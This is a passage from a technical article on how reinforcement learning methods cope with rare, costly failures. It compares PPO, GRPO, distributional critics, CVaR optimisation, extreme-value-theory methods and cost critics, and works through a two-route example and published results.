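In the two-route example, normalisation can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose each batch contains 500 trips on each route. In the 61% of batches without a failure, the standard deviation is 2.5, so fast trips get +1 and safe trips get −1, and the average push on *z* is 0.5 towards the fast route. With one failure, the standard deviation rises to 632, which shrinks the other trips' values, and the push towards the safe route is only 0.014. Over all batches, the average push is about 0.30 towards the fast route, whereas without dividing by the standard deviation it would be 3.75 towards the safe route. A batch would need more than 8,000 trips for the average normalised update to favour the safe route.

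Qi and colleagues object to normalisation for a different reason. As a policy approaches the optimum, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero, but dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the noise that remains. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. Without normalisation, the model fitted these problems about as well as with it and did better on a separate competition test.

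Keeping the raw advantages only partly preserves severity. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point out that popular optimisers such as AdamW make the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient. A large loss can still dominate the direction of the update in its batch, but it doesn't make the step correspondingly longer.

### How far one batch can move the policy

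PPO reuses each batch for several gradient steps and limits how much the policy gains from moving away from the one that collected the data. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip() holds ρ between the two limits. With a negative advantage and ε = 0.2, a common setting, the failed trip stops contributing to the gradient once ρ falls below 0.8. For the fast route, that means a drop from 50% to 40%. Below that point the 499 uneventful trips on the same route still pull the probability up. Getting from 50% to below 1% in steps of this size would take 18 batches, each with a failure of its own.

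Clipping only loosely limits how far an update can move the policy. The first gradient step on a batch starts at ρ = 1, where clipping has no effect, so one large step can overshoot. Clipping is also one-sided, because a negative advantage still affects the update however far ρ rises, as *Know What You Know* (2026) notes.

The same limit allows very little absolute change for unlikely actions. A dangerous action with a probability of 0.1% can fall only to about 0.08% before the penalty stops lowering it, while a common action can fall from 90% to 72%. Qi and colleagues therefore limit the absolute change in probability instead. In their small test, training collapsed with ordinary PPO and stayed stable with the absolute limit, although the failures in that test were only wrong answers.

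The earlier *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2021) measured how well PPO learns when most experience is uninformative. An agent had to choose a partner for a joint task, and the episode ended with the first agreement, which was worth at most 50 points. The paper compared PPO with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tries variants of a policy and moves towards those with the highest total scores. When every candidate was willing to cooperate, all methods reached medians of 46 to 48. When only one in ten was willing, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO averaged 35.7 with a large network and 24.9 with a small one.

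Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that rarity does not affect evolution strategies. However, their rare events were opportunities rather than failures, and they lengthened the episodes to keep the expected number of opportunities per episode the same. Lengthening episodes would not help with a failure that occurs in one episode in 1,000. CMA-ES evaluated 14 candidates per generation, each for one episode, so only 1.4% of generations would contain such a failure.

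### From a critic to a group average

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, each action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes only when the response is complete. PPO trains a critic to predict that reward from every partial response. The critic is often as large as the language model, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

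Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, often 16, and calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1. Developers of closed models generally don't disclose whether their current systems learn with a critic.

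If a model fails on 0.1% of its responses, the chance that a group of 16 contains a failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups carry no signal about the failure. When a group contains one failure and the other 15 responses are equally good, the failure's advantage is −√15, or −3.87, and each of the others gets +0.26. A response that deletes a user's files would get the same −3.87 as one with a formatting error if each was the only bad response in its group.

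A harmful response can also give wrong answers a positive advantage in a mixed group. Suppose eight responses are correct and earn 1, seven are wrong and earn 0, and one is harmful and earns −20,000. The harmful response still gets an advantage of −3.87, but all the others get about +0.26, with a difference of only 0.0002 between right and wrong answers. As *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) explains, GRPO treats a response as negative when its reward is below the group's mean, and here the harmful response pulls the mean below 0. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits division by the standard deviation, preserves the size of the −20,000 loss but still gives the wrong answers positive advantages in such a group.

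A critic can provide a signal even when nothing goes wrong. If it has learned that a step leads to harm 10% of the time, its estimate falls at that step, and with λ well below 1 the step gets a negative advantage even if the response ends well. A group average can't penalise such a near miss. But the critic first has to learn that probability from failures, perhaps on other prompts, and failures are just as rare in its training data.

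Some methods address the opposite kind of uninformative group, in which every response is wrong. In one training run in *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), which used groups of 16, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early on and about 35% at the end. *Know What You Know* gives every response in such a group a base advantage of −1, and *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary response with the highest possible reward before calculating the mean. Neither method helps with rare failures, because the uninformative groups there are the ones in which every response succeeded. Adding an imaginary perfect response to 16 perfect ones leaves every advantage at zero.

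### What wrong answers teach a language model

Most evidence on how language models learn from failure comes from exercises with checkable answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. They compared PPO and GRPO with three alternatives: training on only the correct responses, on only the wrong ones, and on both, with the correct ones given a tenth of their normal weight. The table gives the share of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

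| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, correct at a tenth | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

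Training with penalties alone did nearly as well as full training when the model had one attempt per problem, and it preserved the variety of the model's answers. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also found that training only on wrong answers for hundreds of gradient steps made the model worse. They tested only Qwen models, which already had strong mathematical knowledge.

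Their explanation is that a penalty lowers the score of the sampled token and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If training penalises the model's first choice, the score of an alternative with a probability of 30% rises three times as much as that of one with 10%. In mathematics, a capable model's second choice is often right, but when the penalised action is harmful, the alternative that gains most may be another way of doing the same harm.

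The two kinds of failure also differ in frequency. The untrained model got 37% of single attempts at MATH wrong, so nearly every batch contained many mistakes to learn from, and an error did no damage. The results therefore show that a penalty can improve a model that fails often, but they provide little evidence about one that causes serious harm once in 1,000 responses.

Giving every token in a failed response the same advantage also penalises the correct parts. *TTPO* (2026) describes how correct steps in a failed answer lose probability, a loss that the successful answers in the group normally offset. With one failure in a group of 16, an opening shared by all the responses gets an advantage of −3.87 once and +0.26 fifteen times, which adds up to zero. After the responses diverge, the update penalises every token of the failed one, harmful or not. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*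 (2025) also finds that GRPO sometimes fails to raise a model's confidence in correct answers, or even lowers it, and traces these cases to particular tokens in the wrong answers.

It is less clear which failures are most useful. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes conflicting views on whether long reasoning tasks need negative examples at all. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write plausible but wrong solutions.

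### Whether critics help

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by the alignment *c* between its average update and the true gradient, and by a noise scale ν. For a batch of *B* responses, the expected agreement with the true direction is about

c ÷ √(1 + ν/B)

A critic reduces ν, but its errors can also reduce *c*, and larger batches help only with noise. Suppose *c* = 0.8 and ν = 1,000 with a critic, and *c* = 1 and ν = 4,000 without one. The result is better with the critic at 100 responses (0.24 versus 0.16) but worse at 10,000 (0.76 versus 0.85).

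The experiments broadly followed this pattern. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched PPO once batches reached 256 to 1,024 responses, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. On long tasks in a computer terminal, it matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest size tested, though there was only one training run per setting. In a simulated running task with 200 steps, two of the three PPO versions still outperformed GRPO at 65,536.

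Qi and colleagues found a larger benefit. Their critic predicts only values within the range of possible rewards and learns from final outcomes, and they train the policy on unnormalised advantages. On about 40,300 mathematics problems, with the same total number of responses, their method did better with one response per prompt than Dr. GRPO did with 16. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also finds that methods with a critic learn more from the same number of samples. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning that group averages generally can't replace a critic for assigning credit over time.

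None of these comparisons included a rare disaster. Rarity would make a group average noisier, which favours using a critic, but it would also give the critic few failures to learn from. The bounded critic might also need changes, because with rewards between −20,000 and 10, nearly all ordinary values would lie in the top 0.1% of its range, where its output curve is almost flat.

### Training for rare successes, and for predictable failures

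Two papers from 2026 change the training objective to deal with rare outcomes, though only one is about failures. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailRL, a method meant to keep models producing rare, excellent responses. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, TailRL maximises the average of log P(reward > τ) over all thresholds τ. The logarithm gives a threshold more weight the less often the model exceeds it.

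In one of four experiments, a small language model rewrote slow programs to make them faster. The reward was the speedup, or 0 if the program gave wrong results. At first, only 2.1% of responses were both correct and faster. The model trained with GRPO learned to copy the input, which keeps the program correct and gives a reward of 1. The model trained with TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92, but more of its programs were wrong.

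This trade can be harmful where mistakes are serious. In the two-route example, TailRL's objective is highest for a policy that takes the fast route on 25% of trips. This policy fails once in 4,000 trips and averages 1.25 points, compared with 5 on the safe route. A policy that never takes the fast route scores minus infinity because it has no chance of earning the full 10. CVaR instead measures the worst outcomes, at the opposite end of the distribution.

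In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measure how well a small evaluation predicts the worst failure in a much larger deployment. They give each input a continuous risk score, such as the probability that a model reveals a secret password, then fit a line to the highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to forecast the highest score in deployment. The forecast error is the difference between this forecast and the highest score in a large simulated deployment, and they fine-tune the model to reduce it. Unlike a GRPO reward, the score gives a signal for every input, even when no failure occurs in thousands of responses.

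In the password game, 0.32% of prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. In a grid world where 0.15% of layouts were full of traps, training reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as training to maximise return.

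A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In a trial that omitted the rule blocking gradients that would raise a risk score, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore use that rule in their main method, which also greatly reduced the worst-case risk. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. Because the password score covered only the first token of the reply, they also checked whether training had only moved the leaks later in the reply. They sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, the original and the trained one. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

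## Learning the worst outcomes as well as the average

A value function reduces an action's possible returns to their average. The fast route, with its rare loss of 20,000, has a value of −10.01, and so would a toll road that costs 10.01 on every trip. A developer who would rather pay the toll than risk the large loss can't tell the two routes apart by their values. Rare losses that are less extreme can have little effect on the average. In *RACER* (2024), which trains robot cars to drive fast over rough ground, crashes form a small cluster of very low returns that contributes little to the expected value.

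Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to predict how likely each return is, so the agent can choose actions by their worst outcomes. Whether this helps with rare failures depends on how the critic represents the distribution and how many failures its data contains.

### Predicting a distribution of returns

Write Z(s, a) for the return after action *a* in state *s*, treated as a random quantity. It follows a version of the Bellman equation without the average:

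Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′)

The equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Take the earlier chain of three states, where the last move gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.9. The possible returns from the second state are 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. From the first state they are 2.71 and −6.2, still with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 1.82, as before, but the distribution also includes the one-in-ten chance of a return of −6.2.

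Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proved in 2017 that repeated exact updates of this kind converge. They measured the difference between two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between their outcomes when each distribution's outcomes are lined up from worst to best. Each round of updates shrinks the largest such distance to at most γ times its previous size.

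The C51 algorithm uses 51 fixed bins, spaced evenly over a range that the developer sets in advance, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. To update, the algorithm multiplies each bin's value by γ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between bins, so it splits each probability between the two nearest bins. It then trains the network to match the new probabilities.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed this arrangement. Their network outputs *N* returns, each with a fixed probability of 1/N, and training moves the returns. The *i*-th return estimates a quantile, the value below which a fraction τ = (2i − 1)/2N of all returns lie. The method that trains it, quantile regression, amounts to a simple rule for a single estimate θ and a step size η:

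θ ← θ + ητ if the observed return is higher than θ

θ ← θ − η(1 − τ) if it is lower

The upward and downward steps balance when a fraction τ of returns falls below the estimate θ. For τ = 0.1, each return below θ moves the estimate nine times as far as each return above θ, so the estimate settles where one return in ten is lower.

On Atari games, a smoothed version of this method raised the median score by 33% over C51. Both agents still chose the action with the highest average, so the higher score is little evidence that they avoid rare failures. Dabney and colleagues also stress that the distribution describes the randomness of the environment, not doubt about the estimate. After ten uneventful trips on the fast route, the correct fit to the data puts all the probability on +10, as it would for a route that never fails. Telling a safe route from one that has not failed yet requires a separate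 estimate of model uncertainty.

### The average of the worst outcomes

The most common way to turn a distribution into a cautious choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1%, the worst outcomes on the fast route consist of the 0.1% of trips that fail and another 0.9% that go normally:

CVaR = 0.1 × (−20,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −1,991

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) defines CVaR slightly differently, as the expected return given that the return is at or below the α-quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but not for the fast route. Its 1% quantile is +10, and every trip pays 10 or less, so the second definition averages all trips and gives −10.01. When many outcomes are tied at the quantile, the average must include only enough of them to fill the worst 1%.

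The next table shows how strongly the result depends on α. It includes the earlier variant in which a failure costs only 2,000.

| Fraction of outcomes | Fast route, loss of 20,000 | Fast route, loss of 2,000 | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | −10.01 | 7.99 | 5 |
| Worst 10% | −190.1 | −10.1 | 5 |
| Worst 1% | −1,991 | −191 | 5 |
| Worst 0.1% | −20,000 | −2,000 | 5 |

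With the larger loss, an accurate average is enough to reject the fast route. With the smaller loss, an agent that maximises CVaR chooses the safe route for any α below about 40% and gives up 2.99 points a trip. The developer has to decide whether avoiding failures is worth giving up those points.

These figures come from known probabilities, but an agent that has made 500 trips has to estimate the worst 1% from its five worst trips. In 61% of cases it has had no failure, and its estimate is +10. With one failure, the estimate is (−20,000 + 4 × 10) ÷ 5 = −3,992, about twice the true value. The standard deviation of the worst-1% estimate is about 2,800 points, a hundred times that of the estimated average, because the same few failures are averaged over five trips instead of 500. The amount of data in the tail of the distribution limits how accurate any risk measure can be. *EX-DRL* (2024),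 which applies distributional methods to hedging financial options, gives the same reason for the imprecision of CVaR estimates from quantile critics.

### Failures that fall between the quantiles

Even with unlimited data, a critic can miss a failure because its representation of the return distribution is too coarse. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at 1/64, or about 1.6%. Only 0.1% of trips on the fast route fail, so all 32 quantiles are +10. The critic's average is therefore +10 instead of the true −10.01, and its CVaR is +10 at every level.

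No amount of training would correct this, because it is the best approximation that 32 equally weighted values allow. The Wasserstein distance between 32 values of +10 and the true distribution is 0.001 × 20,010, or about 20. Moving the lowest value to −20,000 would assign the failure a probability of 1/32 and raise the distance to about 605.

Representing a failure rate of 0.1% takes more than 500 quantiles. With 501, the lowest one moves to −20,000, but its weight of 1/501 is twice the true probability, so the average is about −30. With 1,000 quantiles, both the failure's weight and the average are correct.

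But learning the lowest of these 1,000 quantiles is slow, because a step in quantile regression has the same length whether the estimate was off by 20 points or by 20,000. For τ = 0.0005, an estimate between the two outcomes falls by 0.0005η per trip on average. In a table with a step size of η = 1, the estimate takes about 40 million trips to get from +10 to −20,000. A step size of 1,000 would shorten this to about 40,000 trips, but an estimate of the median would then jump by 500 points on every trip.

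*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) removes the fixed grid by making τ an input to the network, which can then estimate any quantile. The standard version draws τ uniformly between 0 and 1 during training, so on average only one draw in 1,000 is below 0.001.

Fixed bins can represent a small probability exactly if their range includes the loss. If the 51 bins cover −10 to 10, the update moves the loss of 20,000 to the lowest bin, and the fast route gets an average of 9.98, the same as with clipped rewards. If they cover −20,000 to 10, the failure has its own bin and the average is correct.

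The wider range introduces an error because the bins are now 400.2 points apart. The safe route's reward of 5 lies between the bins at −390.2 and 10, so the critic assigns it a 1.2% chance of losing 390.2. The estimated average is still 5, but the estimated average for the worst 1% of trips is now −390.2, even though the route has no risk.

### Estimating extreme losses from moderate ones

Insurers and flood planners often have to estimate losses larger than any on record. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics based on the observation that the tails of very different distributions have similar shapes. The relevant theorem concerns the amount by which a loss exceeds a threshold. For a wide class of distributions, as the threshold rises, this excess approaches a generalised Pareto distribution:

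P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rare. The distribution is exponential when ξ = 0, has a heavier tail when ξ is positive, and has a largest possible loss when ξ is negative. Because there are only two parameters, one can estimate them from moderately bad losses and then calculate the probability of much worse ones.

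Somayaji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, built this into a critic. They call the method EVAC, for extreme valued actor–critic. It works as follows:

1. A quantile critic learns the distribution of losses. The 96% quantile of the loss serves as the threshold, so the worst 4% of outcomes form the tail.
2. For each state and action, two further outputs give ξ and σ. Training fits them to excesses that the algorithm draws from the critic's own quantiles above the threshold.
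3. To build a training target, the algorithm draws a return for the next state. With probability 0.96 it uses the ordinary quantiles, and with probability 0.04 it adds a random excess from the fitted tail to the threshold.
4. The critic moves towards the target by quantile regression, and the actor learns to improve the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

The tail in step 2 therefore comes from the critic, not directly from recorded failures, so the fitted tail contains no information about failures the critic has learned nothing about.

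Somayaji and colleagues argue that EVAC reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. Their formulas imply a reduction by a factor of 33 for the 99% quantile, but they use the same number of samples for both methods, and all of EVAC's samples come from the tail. Collecting that many tail samples from the environment takes 25 times as many ordinary samples. With the same total amount of data, the variance falls by a factor of only about 1.3. The argument also treats the threshold as known. A correct two-parameter fit could still be more precise than quantile regression, but the proof doesn't measure that benefit.

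The experiments used three simulated walking or running robots and two navigation tasks. Each task had a risky region, such as a speed above 2.5 for the robot HalfCheetah, where every step carried a 3 to 5% chance of a penalty. The experiments compared EVAC with three actor–critic algorithms that also used quantile critics but had no fitted tail. The table compares EVAC with the best of the three on each measure.

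| Task | Risky steps, EVAC | Risky steps, best other | Reward, EVAC | Reward, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6% | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1% | 257 | 374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 14.8% | 173 | 588 |
| One large hazard | 0.0% | 10.9% | 5.71 | 5.55 |
| Several small hazards | 2.6% | 12.9% | 5.61 | 5.51 |

EVAC's agents avoided the risky region much better, with little or no loss of performance in three tasks but a considerable loss in Hopper and Walker2d. In a separate check, EVAC's critic also predicted returns more accurately than the other critics did. That comparison favours cautious agents, though, because each critic predicted the returns of its own policy, and returns are easier to predict when the agent seldom risks a penalty.

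These penalties were not rare. Somayaji and colleagues call a 5% chance "extreme rare risk" in their slides, but it applies at every risky step, so an agent that spends a tenth of its 100,000 training steps in the risky region receives about 500 penalties. When they lowered the chance of a penalty on HalfCheetah from 10% to 5% and then to 3%, the share of risky steps rose from 1.1% to 2.9% and then to 6.4%. Part of this increase may be reasonable, since the expected penalty for each risky step also fell, but the trend does not justify extrapolating to 0.1%.

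The choice of threshold mattered even more. Lowering it from the 96% quantile to the 90% quantile raised the share of risky steps on HalfCheetah from 2.9% to 35.2%, with large differences between the three trained agents. Somayaji and colleagues attribute this to the theorem, which holds only for sufficiently high thresholds. But a higher threshold also leaves fewer excesses to fit, so a developer can't simply raise it until the theorem applies.

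Small errors in the fitted shape ξ can become large errors when the fit is extrapolated. Suppose that 4% of losses exceed 100, with σ = 50. The loss that only one episode in 10,000 exceeds is then about 400 if ξ = 0 and 2,000 if ξ = 0.5. When the true shape is 0 and ξ is estimated from 20 excesses, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.22. Overestimating ξ by that much would alone raise the estimated loss from 400 to about 730.

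Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present EVO in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. EVO models the total cost of an episode and requires an extreme quantile of it to stay within a limit. It normally fits the tail of the cost distribution with just 20 samples. They observe that extreme costs become rarer as training makes the policy safer, and that single values then dominate the fit. To get more data, they reuse episodes from earlier policies and multiply each cost by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action. This can correct an average, but it changes the shape of a distribution, because a cost of 30 enters the fit as 60 if the current policy is twice as likely to take the action.

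EVO also sets its threshold at the average cost, far below the quantiles that EVAC uses. On training data, the Pareto distribution still fit better than a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs differ little from ordinary ones, and suggest first stretching the costs to enlarge the difference. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses extreme value theory in the policy update itself and, like the other papers, cites the shortage of observations in the far tail.

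All these methods assume that moderate losses are informative about extreme ones, which is plausible when the same mechanism produces both. The speeds of a drone's hard landings can probably help estimate the chance of a landing hard enough to break it, but not the chance of a battery fire, which has a different cause and may have no milder version. The fast route has the same problem because it produces no moderate losses. Before the first failure, every excess over the threshold is zero and the fitted tail has no width, so extreme value theory gives no more warning than an ordinary average.

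### When training on the worst episodes hides the good ones

An actor can also optimize CVaR without a distributional critic. The method collects a batch of *N* episodes and updates the policy using only the worst αN, weighting each in proportion to R − q, where *R* is the episode's return and *q* is the α-quantile of returns in the batch. At α = 1%, it discards 99% of its data.

The discarded episodes include the successful ones, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success and demonstrate with a maze. The agent gains 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes an exponentially distributed penalty with a mean of 32 points. If the agent always takes this path, the penalties in the worst 5% of episodes average about 76 points. The longer path therefore has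 a better CVaR, although its average return is lower.

A standard CVaR method never learned the long path. Early in training, the worst 5% of episodes were those in which the agent met the guard or didn't reach the target. Episodes in which the agent happened to take the long path and succeed were outside that 5%, so they had no influence on the policy.

Learning can stop altogether if the worst returns are all equal. In the maze, up to 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and ended with the same low return. Every episode in the worst 5% then has R = q and therefore a weight of zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β of returns is tied at the bottom, with β larger than α, the probability of escaping within *n* updates is at most

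n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For a million updates with 400 episodes each, α = 5% and β = 25%, this is about one in 80 million.

The same weights give a mixed result in the two-route example. Suppose the actor takes each route half the time, with batches of 1,000 trips and α = 1%. In a batch without a failure, the worst trips are all safe ones with a return of 5, so their weights are zero and the policy does not change. This is better than the ordinary policy gradient, which would move towards the fast route. But if the actor takes the safe route on only 0.5% of trips, the five safe trips are the worst in any batch without a failure, and the update makes them even rarer. This happens in 37% of batches. Failures have a much larger weight, which corrects the direction on average unless normalisation removes the difference in size.

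Greenberg and colleagues' solution, CeSoR, distinguishes low returns caused by bad conditions from those caused by bad decisions. The agent should practise under bad conditions, such as a guard who is often present, but also learn from the decisions that worked there. CeSoR therefore starts with α = 100%, so that the agent learns from every episode, and gradually lowers α to its target. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions lead to low returns and produces those conditions more often, with importance weights to correct for the change. Under ideal sampling, the variance of the update falls by at least a factor of 1/α, which makes up for the discarded data.

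CeSoR learned the long path in the maze. In a driving task, it avoided the accident that the ordinary policy gradient caused, and it stayed closer to the car ahead than the standard CVaR method, which kept an excessive distance. The worst outcomes in these tasks were much more common than one in 1,000. The sampler also requires control over the training conditions, which is usually possible only in simulation.

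Other remedies do not need that control. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* combines the cautious policy with one that maximises the average, so that all episodes contribute to learning. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds an update that raises the α-quantile itself, and reports that this makes CVaR training markedly more sample-efficient. Both methods make better use of the episodes in a batch, but they still cannot learn about a failure that occurs in none of those episodes.

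### Alternatives to fitting a tail

Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, keep the quantile critic but assume no particular shape for the tail. They record the costs of safety violations separately from the ordinary costs of the task. Kernel density estimation turns these records into a smooth distribution by replacing each observed cost with a small bell curve and adding up the curves. The method computes CVaR from this distribution and adds a penalty based on it to the quantile loss:

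loss = (1 − λ) × quantile loss + λ × risk penalty

In simulation, a car-like robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas. With the penalty, it reached the goal more often and collided less than with risk-neutral methods.

Smoothing extends the distribution beyond the observed costs by only about the width of one bell curve. If every recorded violation cost between 0 and 10, smoothing won't reveal that one could cost 20,000. Enwerem and colleagues also warn that for heavy-tailed costs, more samples may not make the estimate much more accurate. In their illustration, costs ranged from 0 to 1 and the bell curves had a fixed width of 0.3, so that much blurring would remain even with unlimited data.

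In *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the developer specifies an acceptable distribution of episode costs, and the algorithm checks whether recent episodes are consistent with it. This avoids estimating the tail. The algorithm divides each cost by the allowed budget and counts anything over the budget as 1. The acceptable distribution then has three parts: a share of episodes with no cost, a tolerated share over budget, and a smooth curve for the episodes in between.

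For the curve, SteinGate uses the kernelized Stein discrepancy, a measure of mismatch that needs only samples and the slope *s*(x) of the logarithm of the reference density. It relies on the fact that, for suitable test functions *f*, the quantity

s(x)f(x) + f′(x)

averages exactly zero if the costs *x* come from the reference distribution. The default curve is a beta distribution with a density proportional to x(1 − x)⁴. If f(x) = x(1 − x), the quantity simplifies to 2 − 7x, which averages zero only if the mean cost is 2/7 of the budget. Other functions test other features of the distribution, and the discrepancy is the largest deviation from zero over a whole family of them.

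The algorithm multiplies the total mismatch by a constant and adds it to the risk of the reference. If the sum stays below a limit, the next update improves the reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces cost. The policy is never marked down for having too few episodes over budget, but it can fail the test if its costs within the budget are too low. With the test function above, a mean of 1/7 produces the same deviation from zero as a mean of 3/7. Chemingui and colleagues treat any persistent mismatch as a sign that either the policy is unsafe or the reference is too strict.

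The table compares SteinGate with EVO and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits only the average cost. It gives the share of episodes that stayed within a cost budget of 25 during the last fifth of training, and the average return of those episodes.

| Task | CPO, within budget | EVO, within budget | SteinGate, within budget | CPO, return | EVO, return | SteinGate, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
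| PointGoal1 | 25.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 19.21 | 3.68 | 9.77 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 22.86 | 3.23 | 12.65 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 47.16 | 44.27 | 46.15 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 18.24 | 15.64 | 16.77 |

SteinGate kept to the budget about as reliably as EVO and earned roughly three to four times as much reward on the two goal tasks, so fitting a tail apparently made EVO more cautious than necessary. Still, 0.2 to 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes went over budget, compared with 0.1% for the fast route. Because the method counts every excess as 1, its safety check does not distinguish a cost of 26 from one of 26 million.

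Chemingui and colleagues also report that SteinGate kept costs under control with only 8, 16 or 32 episodes per check. These small samples are enough when violations are common, as they are early in training on these tasks. If only 0.1% of episodes failed, 97% of 32-episode checks would contain no failure. Most of the others would contain exactly one, giving an estimated failure rate of 3%, about 31 times the true rate.

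## Separate value functions for danger, and limits on cost

EVO, SteinGate and CPO separate costs from rewards and set a limit on the costs. Many methods also train a second critic, called a cost critic or safety critic, that predicts only harm. For a delivery agent, the reward critic would predict the payment and the cost critic would predict the chance of a crash.

One reason to estimate danger separately is that a penalty in the reward has to be set before training starts. With a penalty of 2,000 for a failure, the best policy takes the fast route, and with 20,000 it takes the safe one. A developer who can't choose a penalty may still be able to say how often the agent is allowed to fail.

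Knowledge about danger may also carry over from one task to another. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent can learn to drive more safely if it already knows how to avoid collisions. In *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues add that modularity is an engineering advantage, since a developer can design the task policy and the safety mechanism separately and combine them during operation. However, a cost critic estimates the danger under a particular policy, so it may be wrong about a policy that behaves differently.

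### Three Bellman equations for harm

The simplest cost critic replaces the reward with a cost *c* and predicts the discounted total:

Q(s, a) = E[c + γQ(s′, a′)]

If the aim is to predict whether a failure will happen, the sum has to stop at the first one. Let I(s) be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The equation that Srinivasan and colleagues use is

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γE[Q(s′, a′)]

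With γ = 1 this is the failure probability of Geibel and Wysotzki.

A third form comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that asks from which states a system can stay out of trouble. It takes the larger of the present violation *h* and the discounted next value:

V(s) = max(h(s), γV(s′))

Suppose a robot will cross a hazard on the third, fourth and fifth steps from now, and γ = 0.9. The cost critic's value is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵, or about 1.98, while the other two equations both give 0.9³, or 0.73. If the robot gets stuck in the hazard for 30 steps, the cost critic's value rises to about 7 and the others do not change. The second and third equations always agree when *h* is 0 or 1, but they differ when *h* measures how bad a violation is, such as how far the robot has entered a forbidden zone, because the maximum then keeps the worst moment.

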